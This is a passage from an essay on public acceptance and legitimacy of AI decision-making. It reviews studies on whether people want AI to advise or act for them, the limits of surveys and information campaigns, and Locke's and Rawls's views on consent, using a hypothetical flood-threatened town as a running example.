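Suppose a student approves of six of the ten organisations. A random draw gives her a 60% chance that her tax will go to one of them. If other students share her tastes, a vote is nearly certain to choose one of the six, so a vote is worth paying for even if she gets no satisfaction from voting.

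The experiment doesn't rule out that she also values the vote itself, since she would pay for it in either case. People who expect to lose would be a better test. If they still paid for a vote, they would be paying to have a say rather than to get the outcome they want. In the town, these would be residents who insist on a ballot even though they know their neighbours will outvote them.

Even if influence is only a means to good decisions, people may be unwise to give it up. Residents who are happy with the AI's decisions this year may want a vote in case they are unhappy next year. It also seems risky to assume that people would feel the same about their homes as about a small donation.

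### Asking an adviser and letting it act

People seem to have different standards for an AI they consult and one that acts for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with 121 people from the United States and Britain. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

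Each participant saw replies from three AI advisers. Someone who ranked caring for friends above achievement would see these:

- The first told her to go to the party, because being there shows that she cares.
- The second also told her to go, because turning up would strengthen her reputation.
- The third told her to stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

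When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, they most often (40% of the time) picked the one that shared their values but recommended against the option those values seemed to favour. They picked the adviser that shared their values and recommended that option 31% of the time, and the one that recommended it without sharing their values 29% of the time.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who worries that people only want flattery, but the preference is modest, since random choice would have given each adviser 33%. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking what she would do. Someone who cares a lot about her friends might have wanted to stay at home anyway, in which case the third adviser was telling her what she wanted to hear.

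The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. The adviser that matched on both counts gained 12.9 percentage points on the one that shared only their values, and no adviser was a clear favourite. More people also refused to use any of them. Participants chose none 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

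The rise from 12% to 38% is the most useful of these results, because participants considered the same six tasks in both roles. It suggests that many people who would ask for an AI's opinion on something wouldn't let the AI handle it. The change in their favourite adviser is harder to explain. In the first part they could read each reply and had to choose one, but in the second they had to guess what the advisers would do, so Park and colleagues don't attribute the change to autonomy alone. All the choices were hypothetical.

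In an exploratory analysis, people whose values leaned most strongly in one direction were the least willing to use the advisers for some purposes. They refused 41% of the time to let any adviser draft a message, compared with 16% for people whose values were more evenly balanced. If this holds more widely, the 1,500 residents who are attached to the river may be among the last to accept an AI's help deciding whether to leave.

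People may also want less guidance from an AI adviser than from a human one. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked laypeople about four kinds of advice on health and finance. Two put results first, "complete agency" gave only information, and "guided agency" added a recommendation. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They wanted only information from an AI, but information and a recommendation from a human expert.

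The second half of this result fits earlier work on human experts. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments with 3,867 people facing difficult decisions under uncertainty. People thought less of experts who left the decision entirely to them. They may see a doctor who only lists the options as avoiding her job, while they seem to see an AI that does the same as keeping to its proper role.

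It is hard to give people information without guiding them. The town's AI could tell residents that the risk of a ruinous flood is 1 in 50 a year, or 45% over thirty years. Both figures are correct and neither is a recommendation, but the second would probably persuade more people to leave.

What people say they want may also differ from what they use. *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, a blog post about the study, quotes the study's observation that many people continue to use AI systems that make decisions for them. Wiesenfeld and Nov also point to research in which people were much more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI's, but the difference nearly disappeared when designers gave the AI humanlike features. If a friendly name and a first-person pronoun can do that, a company can get people to accept its AI's advice without improving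 the advice.

### What lies behind a yes or a no

A resident may accept the AI's decisions because she has examined its record, because she doesn't know that a developer paid to have the AI adjusted, or because she has just talked to a persuasive chatbot, whose effect would mostly wear off within months. She would give the same survey answer in all three cases.

People can reject AI decisions on equally poor grounds. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested whether people dislike these decisions only because they are unfamiliar. They gave more than 1,500 workers tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss", and weeks later asked them about using AI in public policy. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), direct experience made little difference to the workers' views, but factual information about AI could shift them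 significantly.

This counts against the hope that people will get used to it. But working for an AI boss is very different from having an AI decide your benefits claim, so a longer or more relevant experience might have had more effect.

Information also has limits. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered studies of German citizens, covering local government services, self-driving cars and predictions of reoffending. In all three areas, people engaged in motivated reasoning, judging the evidence in ways that suited their existing attitudes to AI. This is compatible with the British finding, since facts can move average opinion even if sceptics discount them. But a council that published its AI's excellent record might mostly convince residents who already liked AI.

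A deliberative poll gives people information and time to discuss it before asking their opinion. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes one designed to learn citizens' considered views on government use of AI. For the town, such a poll would be much better than telephoning residents who had never thought about the question. It would help separate objections based on a mistake from those that remain after people learn the facts, though the result would still depend on who chose the facts.

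Even a well-informed majority can accept something that wrongs other people. If 8,500 residents understood the AI perfectly and were happy for it to clear the riverside streets, their approval wouldn't resolve the objection of the 1,500 who said nobody had the right to move them.

### Who was asked

Most of these studies asked people about decisions that would affect them only slightly, or not at all. The EU budget affects all 572 German participants, but the share that reaches any one of them is tiny. The Quinnipiac poll asked American adults in general, most of whom presumably weren't waiting for the results of a scan. Participants in the tax experiment had more at stake, because they were deciding what happened to money they had earned. Margalit and Raviv's participants had worked for the AI boss, but the survey then asked them about public policy.

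In Park and colleagues' tasks, participants refused to let the AI act in personal matters, such as a quarrel with someone close, 37% of the time. They refused 40% of the time when it would screen job candidates, moderate other people's posts or divide a charity donation. Participants were about as willing to let the AI decide for others as for themselves, but Park and colleagues did not ask job candidates whether they would accept the screening.

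*How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?* (Kim, Vegt and colleagues, 2024) studied what patients want from AI in healthcare decisions. *Automation scenarios* (2024) surveyed representative samples of the population in Estonia, Germany and Sweden, including 2,001 people in Germany, about their attitudes to automated public decisions. Such samples avoid the bias of a volunteer panel, but they may include few of the people most affected by a particular decision. If 4% of the Germans had recently claimed a particular benefit, only about 80 of them could say how an automated decision on it would affect them.

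Those 80 might disagree with everyone else. Taxpayers gain when a program catches welfare fraud, but claimants are harmed when it wrongly accuses them, as happened to thousands under Australia's Robodebt system. Similarly, if 9,000 of the town's 10,000 residents want to let the AI decide when to close the flood gates, and all 40 farmers downstream object, a poll that includes the farmers will still show 90% support.

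### Cooperation and consent

Even poorly grounded opinions affect whether an arrangement works. Suppose the AI divides the town's 4,000 cars equally between the two roads, so that the last ones get out at eight, just as the water arrives. If 600 of the drivers it sends to the longer road don't trust it and take the shorter one, 600 cars will still be on the shorter road when the water arrives, and people could drown even though the AI was right about the roads.

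Punishment can't secure this kind of cooperation in time, and governments don't usually rely on it. Engel cites research suggesting that people comply with almost any law mainly because of how officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them. People also become less willing to follow a rule when they see many others break it unpunished. If the AI wrongly refuses a family's relocation grant in spring and nobody will explain why, their neighbours may be slower to obey the AI's evacuation order in autumn.

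Acceptance also matters, in different ways, to philosophers who base the duty to obey on consent. For John Locke, people must actually have consented. A favourable survey answer falls well short of this, because the respondent hasn't agreed to be bound by anything and may not know that a council will treat her answer as permission. But surveys can show whether people are likely to consent. When people refuse to let an AI act for them in 38% of imaginary tasks, a council shouldn't assume that residents would agree to it in real ones.

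John Rawls based legitimacy on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under suitable conditions. On this view, people's current opinions are only evidence of what they would agree to, and weak evidence if they have been misled about the AI or have never thought about it. Their objections may still be useful. For example, engineers planning to clear low-lying streets could easily overlook the graves there until a resident explained why she wouldn't leave.
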